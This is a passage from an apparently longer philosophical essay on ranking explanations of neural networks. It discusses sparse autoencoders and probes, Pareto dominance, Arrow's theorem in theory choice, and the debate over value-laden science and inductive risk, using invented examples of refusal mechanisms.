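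In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested probes in four difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test inputs that differed from the training inputs. Probes based on sparse autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. Joshi and colleagues think such failures are a reason to improve how researchers train and test sparse autoencoders, not to discard them. They think training on one kind of data did not constrain the dictionary enough to determine which entries should work on other data.

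### Useful for what, and for whom

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat usefulness on a practical task as an especially important kind of fruitfulness. This seems to merge usefulness with success at predicting new data. The probability an explanation gives to new data depends on the explanation and the data, but its usefulness also depends on what someone wants to do, what they already know and what other tools they have. An account of a permutation network in terms of cosets is little help to an engineer who has never studied group theory, even if it predicts all the new data.

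Three comparisons from 2025 show how much depends on the task:

- Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, in *AxBench*, compared ways of making two Gemma models write about a chosen concept, and ways of detecting concepts in their activations. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to control the model, ahead of every method that altered its activations. For detection, the best methods included taking the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.
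- Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues, in *SAEBench*, measured more than 200 sparse autoencoders in eight ways, including how well they separate concepts and how well they help to remove knowledge from a model. Better scores on the usual measures, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably bring better results on practical ones. One design did slightly worse on the usual measures and much better at keeping concepts apart.
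- Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, argued that many dictionary entries respond to a concept in the input without having much effect on the output. Choosing entries by their effect on the output made steering with sparse autoencoders two to three times better, and competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

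When tools are compared, a poor result may reflect how the researchers used a tool rather than what it can do, just as a poor bound may reflect a badly written verifier. The ranking also depends on the purpose. Google DeepMind's team found that its sparse probes did one thing well, which was revealing misleading patterns in the training data. Someone who wants to check a dataset could therefore rank the sparse probe first, while someone who only wants to catch harmful prompts would do better with an ordinary one.

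Joshi and colleagues suggest a way to work out which differences between two explanations matter for a given purpose. Suppose two dictionaries contain the same information, but the entries of one are mixtures of the entries of the other. If the mixing is linear and reversible, a classifier that adds up weighted entries can do equally well with both. Steering requires the entries for one concept to stay separate from those for other concepts, though they may be mixed among themselves. Editing a single item of knowledge requires every entry to stay separate. Joshi and colleagues offer these requirements as proposals and list the weakest ones that work in practice as an open question. If they are right, many pairs of dictionaries that are equally good for classification will not be equally good for editing.

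The question "which explanation is more useful?" has a definite answer once it includes the task, the user and the alternatives. Choosing the task is a separate matter that can involve moral stakes.

### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

Google DeepMind's team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after the disappointing results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues on that team recommended judging research by its success on proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen because progress on them should bring researchers closer to their ultimate goals. Success on such a task counts even if nobody has reverse-engineered the network.

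The best argument for testing explanations on practical tasks is that the usual internal measures are too easy to satisfy. A dictionary can have low reconstruction error and few active entries without matching anything the model uses. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatic descriptions of dictionary entries can score highly even on random structure. A practical task with a strong baseline is much harder to pass by accident, and using such tasks would have shown much earlier that simple probes were beating dictionaries.

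But a method can succeed at a practical task without explaining anything. Prompting was the best steering method in *AxBench*, but a prompt contains no account of the network. A false explanation can also be useful. Ptolemy's system predicted the positions of the planets at least as accurately as Copernicus's, so an astronomer who judged the two by their predictions alone would have had no reason to prefer the one that put the sun in the middle.

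In reply, Joshi and colleagues challenge the pragmatic approach itself. They argue that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail at the goal. This requires identifiability, which the pragmatic approach was meant to avoid. Their example is sparse probes that work on familiar prompts but fail on unfamiliar ones.

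A pragmatist can reasonably respond by adding unfamiliar prompts to the proxy task, as Google DeepMind's team did. This works as long as researchers can produce the conditions they are worried about. It is a much weaker response for situations that nobody can test in advance, such as a kind of misuse that does not exist yet. In those situations, the only reason to expect the method to keep working is some belief about why it works, and its usefulness so far doesn't show that the belief is true.

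### Which evidence supports which claim

To keep usefulness and truth apart, Joshi and colleagues sort claims by a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each level needs stronger evidence than the one before. They apply it to a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer correlate with refusal | Someone can predict refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
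| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Interventions here affect refusal in the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism, or it will work against new tricks |
| A particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt | The change would have worked in that case | It would work on other prompts |

Most successful steering results belong in the middle row. If adding a direction to the activations makes a model more polite, that shows the direction can control politeness. It doesn't show that the model uses the direction to represent politeness, because the direction may mix several concepts or act through a normally dormant pathway. To support the stronger claim, Joshi and colleagues would look for a direction that also works on other kinds of input, affects little besides politeness, and combines predictably with the rest of the model's computation.

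They consider claims of the last kind largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. That seems too pessimistic when the prompt and the change are both specified, since a researcher can make the change and rerun the network on the same prompt. Claims that a component was necessary are harder to verify, because someone must first say what else in the network stays fixed and whether other parts may compensate.

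Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, papers used "encodes" for results that showed only that an intervention had an effect. The figure is rough because it depends on matching ordinary verbs to levels of evidence, and because the annotators barely agreed on how confident to be in their judgements. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

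Loose wording can distort a ranking. Suppose one team writes that a dictionary entry "encodes" refusal because it is active whenever the model refuses, and another writes that a steering direction "controls" refusal because adding it makes the model refuse. These statements can both be true, though they sound like rival accounts of the same mechanism. They conflict only if each team claims to have found the variable the model uses, and neither result is enough to show that. An interchange intervention on each candidate, using prompts from outside both teams' experiments, would be a much better test.

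## Combining the criteria into one ranking

A researcher can measure several explanations on several criteria and still not know which one to prefer. Suppose three invented explanations of the same network give these results:

| Explanation | Outputs matched | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 400 bits |
| B | 95% | 100 bits |
| C | 94% | 150 bits |

B matches more outputs than C and is also shorter, so anyone who cares about accuracy and brevity should rank B above C, however much they care about each. This ranking requires no weights because B dominates C, meaning that B is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

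A is more accurate and B is shorter, so neither dominates the other. Both are on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option dominates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest aiming for the best point on the frontier when virtues conflict, but someone still has to decide which point is best.

Dominance also becomes rarer with more criteria. If each criterion were independently equally likely to favour either of two explanations, one would dominate the other half the time with two criteria, but only one time in sixteen with five. B's one-point lead in accuracy over C could easily be due to chance if the researcher estimated each accuracy from a separate random sample of 1,000 inputs, because the margin of error on the difference would be about two points. Testing both explanations on the same inputs would usually narrow the margin.

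### Why Kuhn expected disagreement

Kuhn argued that two scientists can accept the same five criteria, know the same facts and still choose different theories, without either being irrational.

One reason is that the criteria are imprecise. Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's for explaining roughly why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, since it needed one circle per planet instead of two. But it did not reduce the work of calculating where a planet would be on a given night, which was the astronomers' job.

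The other reason is that the criteria conflict. Counting circles favoured Copernicus, but consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the accepted explanations of falling stones and water pumps required a stationary Earth. Even a single criterion, such as accuracy, can favour each theory in a different respect. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory had hardly tried to do, but the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than the ores they come from. Chemists who wanted the more accurate theory had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

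Kuhn concluded that the criteria guide choice as values do, not as an algorithm would. Two people who value both honesty and kindness can still disagree about what to tell a friend.

Okasha (2011) argues in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that imprecision in the criteria is part of the conflict between them. If "simple" has two meanings, we can split it into two precise criteria, but then we have to weigh them against each other. In the case of addition modulo 59, the lookup table had fewer parts and the rule took fewer bits. Counting parts and bits separately removes the ambiguity, but we then have to choose how much weight to give each.

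Okasha also points out that Kuhn thought many algorithms were acceptable, each with different weights, and that nothing singled out one of them as correct. An algorithm that ranked C above B on the figures above would still be plainly wrong.

### Reporting a range of weights

The simplest way to combine accuracy and length is to subtract a penalty for each bit:

score = percentage of outputs matched − (w × number of bits)

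Here w is the value of one bit in percentage points. A and B tie when 99 − 400w equals 95 − 100w, which gives w = 4/300, or about 0.013. A and C tie at 5/250, or 0.02. B beats C for every w above zero. So there are only three possible rankings:

| Value of one bit | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.013 points | A, B, C |
| Between 0.013 and 0.02 points | B, A, C |
| More than 0.02 points | B, C, A |

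A researcher who publishes this table can let each reader choose their own weight. A reader who would give up a point of accuracy to save 100 bits values each bit at 0.01 points and should choose A, while one who would give up a point to save 50 bits should choose B.

The boundaries also have error margins. With separate samples of 1,000 inputs, the true gap between A and B could plausibly be from 2.5 to 5.5 points, so the weight at which they tie could be between about 0.008 and 0.018. A reader whose weight falls in that range needs more data before choosing.

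Weights can also rule out explanations that dominance does not. Suppose a fourth explanation, D, matches 96 per cent of outputs in 380 bits. Nothing dominates it, because A is longer and B is less accurate. But A scores higher than D whenever a bit is worth less than 0.15 points, and B scores higher than D whenever a bit is worth more than about 0.004. Together these ranges cover every possible weight, so D never ranks first.

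That result depends on choosing a score that adds and subtracts the figures. The two-part code from the discussion of simplicity combines the same figures differently, with the number of inputs acting as the weight. If the network answers yes or no, A and B tie under this code at about 1,460 inputs. A researcher who picks a number of inputs therefore also chooses how much accuracy a bit is worth, whether or not they think of it as a weight.

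### When there are only rankings

All of this relied on having numbers. Scope rarely comes with one, and a researcher may be able to say only that C covers the most behaviours, then A, then B. B then no longer dominates C. If we keep only the order on each criterion, we have:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

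The natural rule of preferring whichever explanation wins on most criteria can produce a cycle. For example, explanation A might beat B on fit and scope, B might beat C on fit and simplicity, and C might beat A on simplicity and scope. No explanation is then best. If a researcher compares two of them and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins.

Giving points for places doesn't help here. With two points for first place and one for second, all three explanations get three points.

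### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem is about how a society might combine its members' preferences into one. Okasha applies it to science by treating each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories. He thinks a reasonable rule for combining the rankings should meet four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an overall ranking whatever order the theories have on each criterion.
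- Weak Pareto: if one theory is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria order those two, and not on where any other theory comes.
- Non-dictatorship: no criterion is so powerful that a theory that does better on it always ranks higher overall.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule for comparing three or more theories can meet all four conditions and always produce a ranking without cycles, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A.

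Majority rule fails because it can produce cycles. The points rule avoids cycles but breaks the independence condition. Suppose we compare A and B on fit and simplicity alone, with one point for first place. They tie, with a point each. Then someone proposes E, which matches 97 per cent of outputs in 450 bits. A dominates E, so nobody should choose E. But with three candidates, and two points for first place and one for second, A gets three points and B gets two. Adding E has put A ahead of B, although neither A nor B has changed.

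Okasha argues that if the conditions are right, the problem is worse than the one Kuhn described. When there are too many acceptable rules, we can look for further conditions to narrow them down, or accept that reasonable scientists may use different ones, but neither response helps if there are no acceptable rules.

Majority rule meets all the conditions when only two theories are compared, but a network can have more than two competing explanations. Wu and colleagues added a third account of permutation networks to the existing two, which were based on matrices and cosets. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of candidate explanations for some much smaller networks.

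Another option is to accept a dictator, a criterion that overrides all the others. An empiricist might let fit with the data settle every comparison and use simplicity only to break ties. The main objection for neural networks is that an exact copy of the network fits perfectly, so it would beat every explanation that leaves anything out. Okasha's objection, that the theory that fits best has often fitted noise in the data as well, is weaker here because a network's outputs usually contain no noise. If simplicity were the dictator, the shortest explanation would win however inaccurate it was.

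### Richer measurement

Okasha's preferred way to avoid Arrow's result comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who attributed the result largely to how little information rankings contain. A ranking doesn't show how far apart two options are, or how one voter's gain compares with another's loss.

For example, suppose someone finds a way to write A in 200 bits instead of 400. The order by length is still B, C, A, so a rule that uses only rankings must give the same result as before. The weighted score uses the numbers themselves, so its result can change. If a bit is worth 0.02 points, B leads A by 93 to 91 before the change, and A leads B by 95 to 93 after it.

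Sen showed that the impossibility remains even with numerical scores, unless the scores can be compared across voters, or here across criteria. Okasha thinks they sometimes can. Bayesians, for example, rank theories by multiplying a theory's prior probability by the probability it gives to the evidence, and both numbers are on the same fixed scale. Akaike's formula for combining fit and simplicity is another example. Comparisons can also work when each criterion has a natural zero, because percentage differences are then meaningful. We can say, for instance, that one theory has 10 per cent less scope than another but is 15 per cent more accurate.

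Many rules meet Arrow's conditions in this way. For example, each value of w in the weighted score gives a different rule. Okasha accepts that escaping Arrow's problem may bring back Kuhn's, unless there are good arguments for one rule. Bayesians and defenders of Akaike's formula both claim to have such arguments.

Stegenga (2015), in a reply also titled *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that the richer information is available often enough. Counting parameters works for curves, but when biologists in the 1940s debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, neither theory had parameters to count. He and Okasha both think fruitfulness may allow only a ranking. According to Stegenga, if one criterion has numbers and another has only an order, at least one non-arbitrary way to put them on the same scale is to keep only the order the numbers give, but this brings back Arrow's problem.

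He adds that even the numbers depend on convention. Statisticians usually measure fit by squaring the errors and adding them up, but they could as easily raise the errors to the fourth power. The choice of formula can also change how A and B rank. If we divide the percentage of outputs matched by the number of bits, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.95, so B wins. If we multiply the percentage of errors by the number of bits, where a lower score is better, A gets 400 and B gets 500, so A wins. Both rules combine length with fit, and neither uses an explicitly chosen weight. They disagree because the gap in fit between A and B is proportionally small when measured as "percentage right" and large when measured as "percentage wrong", although the two measures contain the same information.

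Stegenga also objects that scope, fruitfulness and the other criteria no longer appear in the Bayesian example. If they help to determine the probabilities, some rule must first combine them, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule too. This seems less of a problem for Wojtowicz and DeDeo's approach, where descriptiveness and co-explanation are parts of a single probability and add up. But a theory's simplicity usually affects its prior probability, and the laws of probability don't determine how much.

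### Morreau's objection

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, rejects the condition of unrestricted domain because it requires a rule to handle combinations of rankings that can never occur. His example is an invented science with seven theories, which scientists judge by fit and simplicity. If ties are allowed, seven theories can be ordered in 47,293 ways, so there are more than two billion possible pairs of orderings, one for fit and one for simplicity. In his model, at most 511 of these pairs can arise.

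Most of the combinations are impossible because there is only one order by simplicity. New data can change how well a theory fits but not how simple it is. Logic also limits the possible orders by fit. Every straight line is a parabola with one parameter set to zero, so the best parabola always fits at least as well as the best line.

The same restrictions apply to explanations of networks. Once a researcher has chosen a description language, an explanation's length doesn't depend on what the network does. If a family of alignment maps includes all rotations, its best map scores at least as well as the best rotation on the examples used to find it.

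For a single network and a fixed set of tests, there is only one combination of rankings, so Arrow's theorem does not apply. In the example with three criteria, a rule that simply declared the order to be A, C, B would meet the other three conditions, but nobody would have any reason to accept it. We expect a good rule to give similar verdicts in similar cases, and Morreau shows that this expectation brings back part of the problem. He calls a rule neutral if it treats two pairs of theories alike whenever the criteria order them in the same way. If the theories are varied enough that every possible pattern of rankings of three theories occurs somewhere, a neutral rule that uses only rankings and respects unanimity must have a dictator.

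Morreau invents an example with this much variety and leaves open whether real science has it. He sees no reason for ecology and physics to weigh fit and simplicity in the same way, but expects consistency among similar cases within a field. Interpretability probably has enough variety, because researchers propose many explanations for many networks. So his objection helps someone comparing a few explanations of one network much more than someone who wants a benchmark that ranks explanations of hundreds of networks by a single rule.

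### Numbers for fit and length, something else for scope

Richer measurement works better for network explanations than for most of the historical cases, because fit and length are both numbers. Stegenga is right that these numbers depend on conventions, such as how to measure errors and which language to count bits in. But researchers can state their conventions, and others can check whether changing them changes the ranking.

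Scope is harder to measure because the number of tasks an explanation covers depends on how finely someone divides them. Identifying who receives a gift could count as one task or as a separate task for each type of sentence.

It may be enough to work out how much scope would have to be worth for C to rank first. If a bit is worth 0.01 points, A scores 95, B scores 94 and C scores 92.5 before counting scope. C ranks first only if its wider scope is worth more than 2.5 points compared with A and more than 1.5 points compared with B. A researcher can publish those thresholds without putting a number on scope, though readers still have to judge whether the extra scope is worth that much.

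Some philosophers suggest grades instead. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes judging theories on every criterion in the same vocabulary, so that "good" scope and "good" fit are comparable. Here is how that might work with three points for excellent, two for good and one for poor:

| Explanation | Fit | Simplicity | Scope | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
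| A | Excellent | Poor | Good | 6 |
| B | Excellent | Excellent | Poor | 7 |
| C | Good | Good | Excellent | 7 |

The circle is gone, but the result depends on the cutoffs between grades. If excellent fit requires 97 per cent instead of 95, B's fit is only good, and C alone comes first. Adding points also assumes that the step from poor to good is worth as much as the step from good to excellent. Boyer-Kassem (2026) avoids that assumption in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* by using grades that have an order but no fixed distance between them. One rule that needs only the order is to compare each explanation's middle grade. In the table, this rule puts B first, because B's middle grade is excellent and the others' are good.

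We could also ask for less than a complete ranking. Bradley (2013) argues in *Rational theory choice* that a more careful view of what rationality requires avoids Okasha's conclusion. If rationality only requires us to rule out some theories, dominance can rule out some of them without weights. On fit and length alone, it rules out C and leaves A and B. Two researchers who weigh fit against length differently can both accept this modest result.

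### The explanatory virtues framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the most systematic attempt to combine the criteria for neural networks. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework includes the Bayesian virtues, Kuhn's five criteria, and the requirements that an explanation be falsifiable and hard to vary. It also adds "nomologicity", or appealing to general laws. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is such a law, whereas "all the members of this school board are bald" could be true by coincidence.

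The framework includes a table that rates clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuits and compact proofs on fourteen virtues. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and assumes that the network treats everything in a group much like a typical member. Each method gets a tick, a circle or a cross for how well it takes each virtue into account. Circuits and compact proofs get a tick for giving causal steps, sparse autoencoders get a circle and clustering gets a cross. Compact proofs get a circle for appealing to general laws, and the other three methods get crosses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that compact proofs are promising and that the field should work on simplicity, unification and general laws.

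The table rates methods, so it can't rank two explanations that come from the same method or are evaluated with the same test. Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to evaluate both the coset and permuted-vector explanations, which did very differently, but the table has only one column for compact proofs. The methods also have different purposes, since someone could search for a circuit and then use a compact proof to test it. To rank particular explanations, a researcher has to go back to the formulas for each virtue, and the framework has no formula for combining all the virtues.

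Ayonrinde and Jaburi set the ratings themselves, using a rubric that describes what earns each mark. They write that other researchers can reproduce the table by applying the rubric, and that this makes the ratings more than subjective preferences. The rubric does make the ratings easier to challenge, but they don't report anyone else applying it. Some of its wording also leaves a lot to judgement, such as the rule that a method gets a circle for unification if it "has the potential to recognise some unification".

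The rubric also settles questions that the rest of the paper leaves open. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the right measure of simplicity as an open problem, yet the rubric gives a tick only to methods that use description length or Kolmogorov complexity, and a circle to those that count parts. Their formula for consistency requires only that an explanation not contradict itself, but the rubric also requires repeated runs of a method to agree. Sparse autoencoders would do badly on this second requirement because their dictionaries depend heavily on the random starting weights.

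The paper puts an exclamation mark beside falsifiability and giving causal steps, meaning that an explanation must have these virtues to count at all. They work as a filter, so they need no weights. The paper puts a star beside simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary, which it describes as the virtues "that we consider to be the most important".

Their main illustration is the complete record of a network's calculation. By their own assessment, the record has seven of the fourteen virtues, including accuracy and precision, and lacks the other seven, including all three starred ones. This is a good argument against counting virtues, because the record explains almost nothing and still has half of them. But it doesn't show that these three should be the starred ones, because starring simplicity and unification would also rule out the record.

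The stars don't work as weights either, because they don't determine how much fruitfulness to give up for a shorter explanation, and choosing between A and B requires that kind of trade-off. The starred virtues also overlap. The formula for being hard to vary already includes a penalty for complexity, so scoring each starred virtue separately would count simplicity twice. Accuracy has no star, although Kuhn thought it came closest to being decisive. It still has a lot of influence, because it is part of the formula for being hard to vary, and fruitfulness is accuracy on new data.

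The list of virtues isn't final either. An appendix includes another candidate, local decodability, meaning that someone can use one part of an explanation without working through the whole. Stegenga notes that philosophers have never agreed on a list. Longino's, for example, includes novelty and applicability to human needs. Adding a virtue can change which explanations dominate others, as adding scope did for B and C.

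Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers who use explanations for different purposes can trade off the virtues differently, and in a note they call the choice of explanation "value-laden". They still consider the three starred virtues the most important overall. Someone using the framework to choose between A and B would have to replace the stars with weights suited to their own purpose, and could then report the range of weights that would lead to the same choice.

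## Whether dependence on values is a defect, and how it can be managed

A researcher who weights the ranking criteria to suit a purpose lets something other than evidence influence which explanation ranks first. Many scientists would call that a defect because it violates the value-free ideal, the principle that scientists should keep moral, political and practical concerns out of gathering evidence and assessing theories as far as possible.

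In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino explains why the ideal of value-free science appeals to people. We want scientists to accept theories impartially and not through wishful thinking, and we want a result that holds for one community to hold for any other, however different its values. She shares these aims but thinks the ideal is a poor way to achieve them.

### Which values the ideal allows

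Defenders of the value-free ideal usually accept that scientists make judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* quotes the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who called theory appraisal "a complex form of value judgment", mainly meaning judgements about epistemic values such as accuracy and coherence. He accepted that other values sometimes affect which theory scientists first adopt, but expected continued testing against epistemic values to remove that influence. On this view, a researcher may weigh an explanation's accuracy against its length, but may not count the money a company would lose if the explanation were false.

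This requires a way to tell which values are epistemic, and philosophers disagree about that. Larry Laudan argued in *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social* (2004) that scope isn't an epistemic value, because a theory can be true without covering much. Extending an explanation can make it less likely to be true. For example, "this component copies names and numbers" cannot be more probable than "this component copies names". Laudan thought scientists had good reasons to prize scope, but he didn't think it was a sign of truth.

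Longino had earlier proposed a list of values that conflicts with Kuhn's. She keeps agreement with the evidence, but prefers novelty to consistency with accepted theories, and complex interaction among causes to simplicity. In the network whose output was A OR B, simplicity favoured the wrong circuits, and a preference for several causes would have favoured the right one. But the same preference would mislead someone studying a network with a single pathway. Neither list suits every subject, so researchers have to find out which suits the networks they study.

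She also argues that values can enter scientific reasoning through background assumptions. To infer from a correlation that a hormone causes a behaviour, a biologist has to assume that such hormones regulate the process and don't just accompany it. Logic and observation alone can't remove every such assumption, so nobody can guarantee that a scientist's social values didn't influence which assumptions they made. This shows that values can influence an inference, but not that they did so in a particular case. Interpretability researchers make similar assumptions, for instance that removing a component reveals its normal role, but they can often test them on the network itself.

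### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make value judgements within the research itself, when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner thought that the usual arguments against value-free science were weak. For example, scientists use values to choose their topics, but a defender of the ideal can reply that this happens before the research starts.

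Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Suppose the evidence gives a probability of 0.8 to the explanation that a single component makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Wrongly accepting it would cost nine units, perhaps because engineers would then protect only that component, and wrongly rejecting it would cost one:

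expected cost of accepting = 0.2 × 9 = 1.8

expected cost of rejecting = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

Rejecting is cheaper, so the explanation fails. In general, it passes only if its probability is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of wrongly accepting ÷ (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)

If wrongly accepting an explanation is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the explanation needs a probability of 0.9 to be accepted. An explanation with a probability of 0.8 would therefore fail, but on the same evidence it would pass if the two errors were equally bad, because the threshold would then be 0.5. It passes whenever wrongly accepting it is less than four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it.

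How serious a mistake would be affects how probable an explanation must be before we accept it, but not which explanation is more probable. If the only rival has a probability of 0.2, it is less probable than the first explanation, however serious a mistake would be. Someone who only wants to know which explanation is more probable can therefore ignore the stakes.

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that value-free science would be unacceptable in research that informs public policy, even if scientists could achieve it. She has also argued that inductive risk arises well before scientists reach a conclusion. In studies of the pollutant dioxin, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Classifying a borderline slide risks overstating or understating the danger. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they count refusals,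 because a model sometimes apologises and then answers half the question.

### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He thought their job was to assign probabilities and leave decisions to the people who have to act. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor wants for children and a vet wants for pet monkeys. The evidence might be strong enough for the monkeys but not for the children, in which case a scientist who accepts the hypothesis that the batch is safe misleads the doctor, and one who rejects it misleads the vet. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for anyone with less at stake. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch is safe, the doctor and the vet can each decide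 whether it is high enough for their purpose.

Similarly, an explanation of refusal that has a 0.8 probability of being correct could be good enough for a researcher deciding which experiment to run next, but not for an engineer deciding whether to remove a safety filter.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, which also requires deciding whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives hypotheses their probabilities, and that it doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without saying how probable they are.

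The lack of a theory of probability is a serious problem for interpretability. An interchange-intervention accuracy of 98 per cent doesn't mean that the explanation has a 98 per cent chance of being true, since even untrained networks can score highly. To get a probability, a researcher also needs starting probabilities for the explanation and its rivals. Suppose the results are four times as likely under one explanation as under its only rival. The first explanation then has a probability of 0.8 if both seemed equally probable at the start, but about 0.67 if the rival seemed twice as probable. The researcher can avoid this choice by reporting the factor of four and letting readers supply their own starting probabilities, but this still assumes that nobody has overlooked a third explanation.

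Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) also argues that scientists can qualify a claim until no reasonable person would doubt it, whatever the stakes. For example, accepting "This component causes the model's refusals" requires a threshold for how much evidence is enough, but accepting "Disabling this component stopped 940 of 1,000 refusals in our test" hardly does. Qualifying claims works well for the measurements behind a ranking, but less well for someone who needs to know what the component will do on other prompts, because the qualified claim doesn't cover them.

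Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's argument was faulty but defends his conclusion. Part of her case concerns how scientists have to communicate their results. Suppose a safety report allows only "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence, and a researcher's confidence lies between moderate and high. Either word will mislead readers slightly, so it seems reasonable to consider which mistake would do more harm. A finer scale would reduce the problem.

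### When the stakes change the order

Stakes can change the order if we rank explanations by how safe it is to rely on them. Suppose explanation X, with a probability of 0.6, is that one component produces a model's refusals. Explanation Y, with a probability of 0.4, is that a second component takes over when the first fails. Engineers who want to switch refusals off for a controlled test could rely on X and disable one component, or rely on Y and disable both. If X is wrong, the test is worthless, which costs ten units. If Y is wrong, they have done a little unnecessary work, which costs one:

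expected cost of relying on X = 0.4 × 10 = 4

expected cost of relying on Y = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The engineers should plan for Y even though they think X is more likely. The consequences of being wrong affect which explanation they should act on, but not which one they should believe.

This distinction is harder to maintain when every explanation is a summary with some errors, because someone has to decide which errors count and how much. Here are two invented explanations of one model:

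| Explanation | Errors on ordinary prompts (99% of use) | Errors on rare prompts (1% of use) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40% | 1.39% |
| B | 3% | 5% | 3.02% |

A is better on average, but B is better when each explanation is judged on its worst group of prompts. If the rare prompts are requests for help with weapons, an error on one may matter more than an error on an ordinary prompt. B ranks first once such an error matters more than about 5.7 times as much. The stakes then change the ranking without anyone estimating the probability of either explanation.

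The error rates don't depend on the stakes, so researchers can publish them separately for each group of prompts and let readers weigh them. But they can do this only for groups they thought to separate. Readers given only the average errors would choose A and couldn't discover that the ranking depends on how serious the mistakes are.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey objected that someone who always follows this rule acts as if nature were an opponent who knows what they fear. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right, but said that nobody had explained when. One fairly clear case is a neural network whose users are searching for prompts that get past its safeguards. The opponent is then real, and the rare prompts on which an explanation fails may not stay rare. Judging A and B by their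 worst group may then be a better forecast of how people will use the model, not just pessimism.

### Theory-laden and value-laden explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the value-free ideal for mechanistic interpretability. They argue that the best explanation depends on who wants it, because explanations depend on both the interpreter's existing concepts and expectations (they are theory-laden) and what the interpreter wants to do (they are value-laden).

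Sparse autoencoders illustrate theory-ladenness. Anyone who trains one assumes that the network's features are linear and that only a few are active at a time, so the resulting dictionary doesn't come from the data alone. Some popular designs discard weak activations, so researchers who use them also assume that a feature is rarely both weak and important.

These assumptions are not value judgements, because they can be false and researchers can look for evidence against them, for instance by checking whether weakly active features affect the output. Joshi and colleagues offer a comparison with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that seem identical to someone who can only look at them and weigh them. A magnet reveals the difference. That filing is magnetised whichever tools people use, although their tools affect what they discover.

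The case that ranking explanations depends on values rests mainly on precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. A fully precise explanation would include a lot of noise. Someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the interpreter must also choose how to measure precision.

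The choice of what to compare can reverse a ranking. Suppose a network gives "yes" a probability of 51 per cent, while one circuit gives it 49 per cent and another gives it 99 per cent. If we compare only the more probable answer, the second circuit matches the network and the first does not. If we compare the probabilities, the first is far closer. Someone who will see only the answer has a reason to prefer the second circuit on this input, while someone who wants to know how confident the network is should prefer the first.

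Ayonrinde and Jaburi's arguments vary in strength. They point out that researchers' hopes influence which methods and results interest them, but Rudner had already explained why defenders of the value-free ideal can accept this. A much stronger argument, which is Rudner's own, is that practical aims affect how much evidence researchers require. They also suggest that an unattainable ideal can't be reasonable, but a defender could answer that scientists are right to reduce measurement error even though they never eliminate it.

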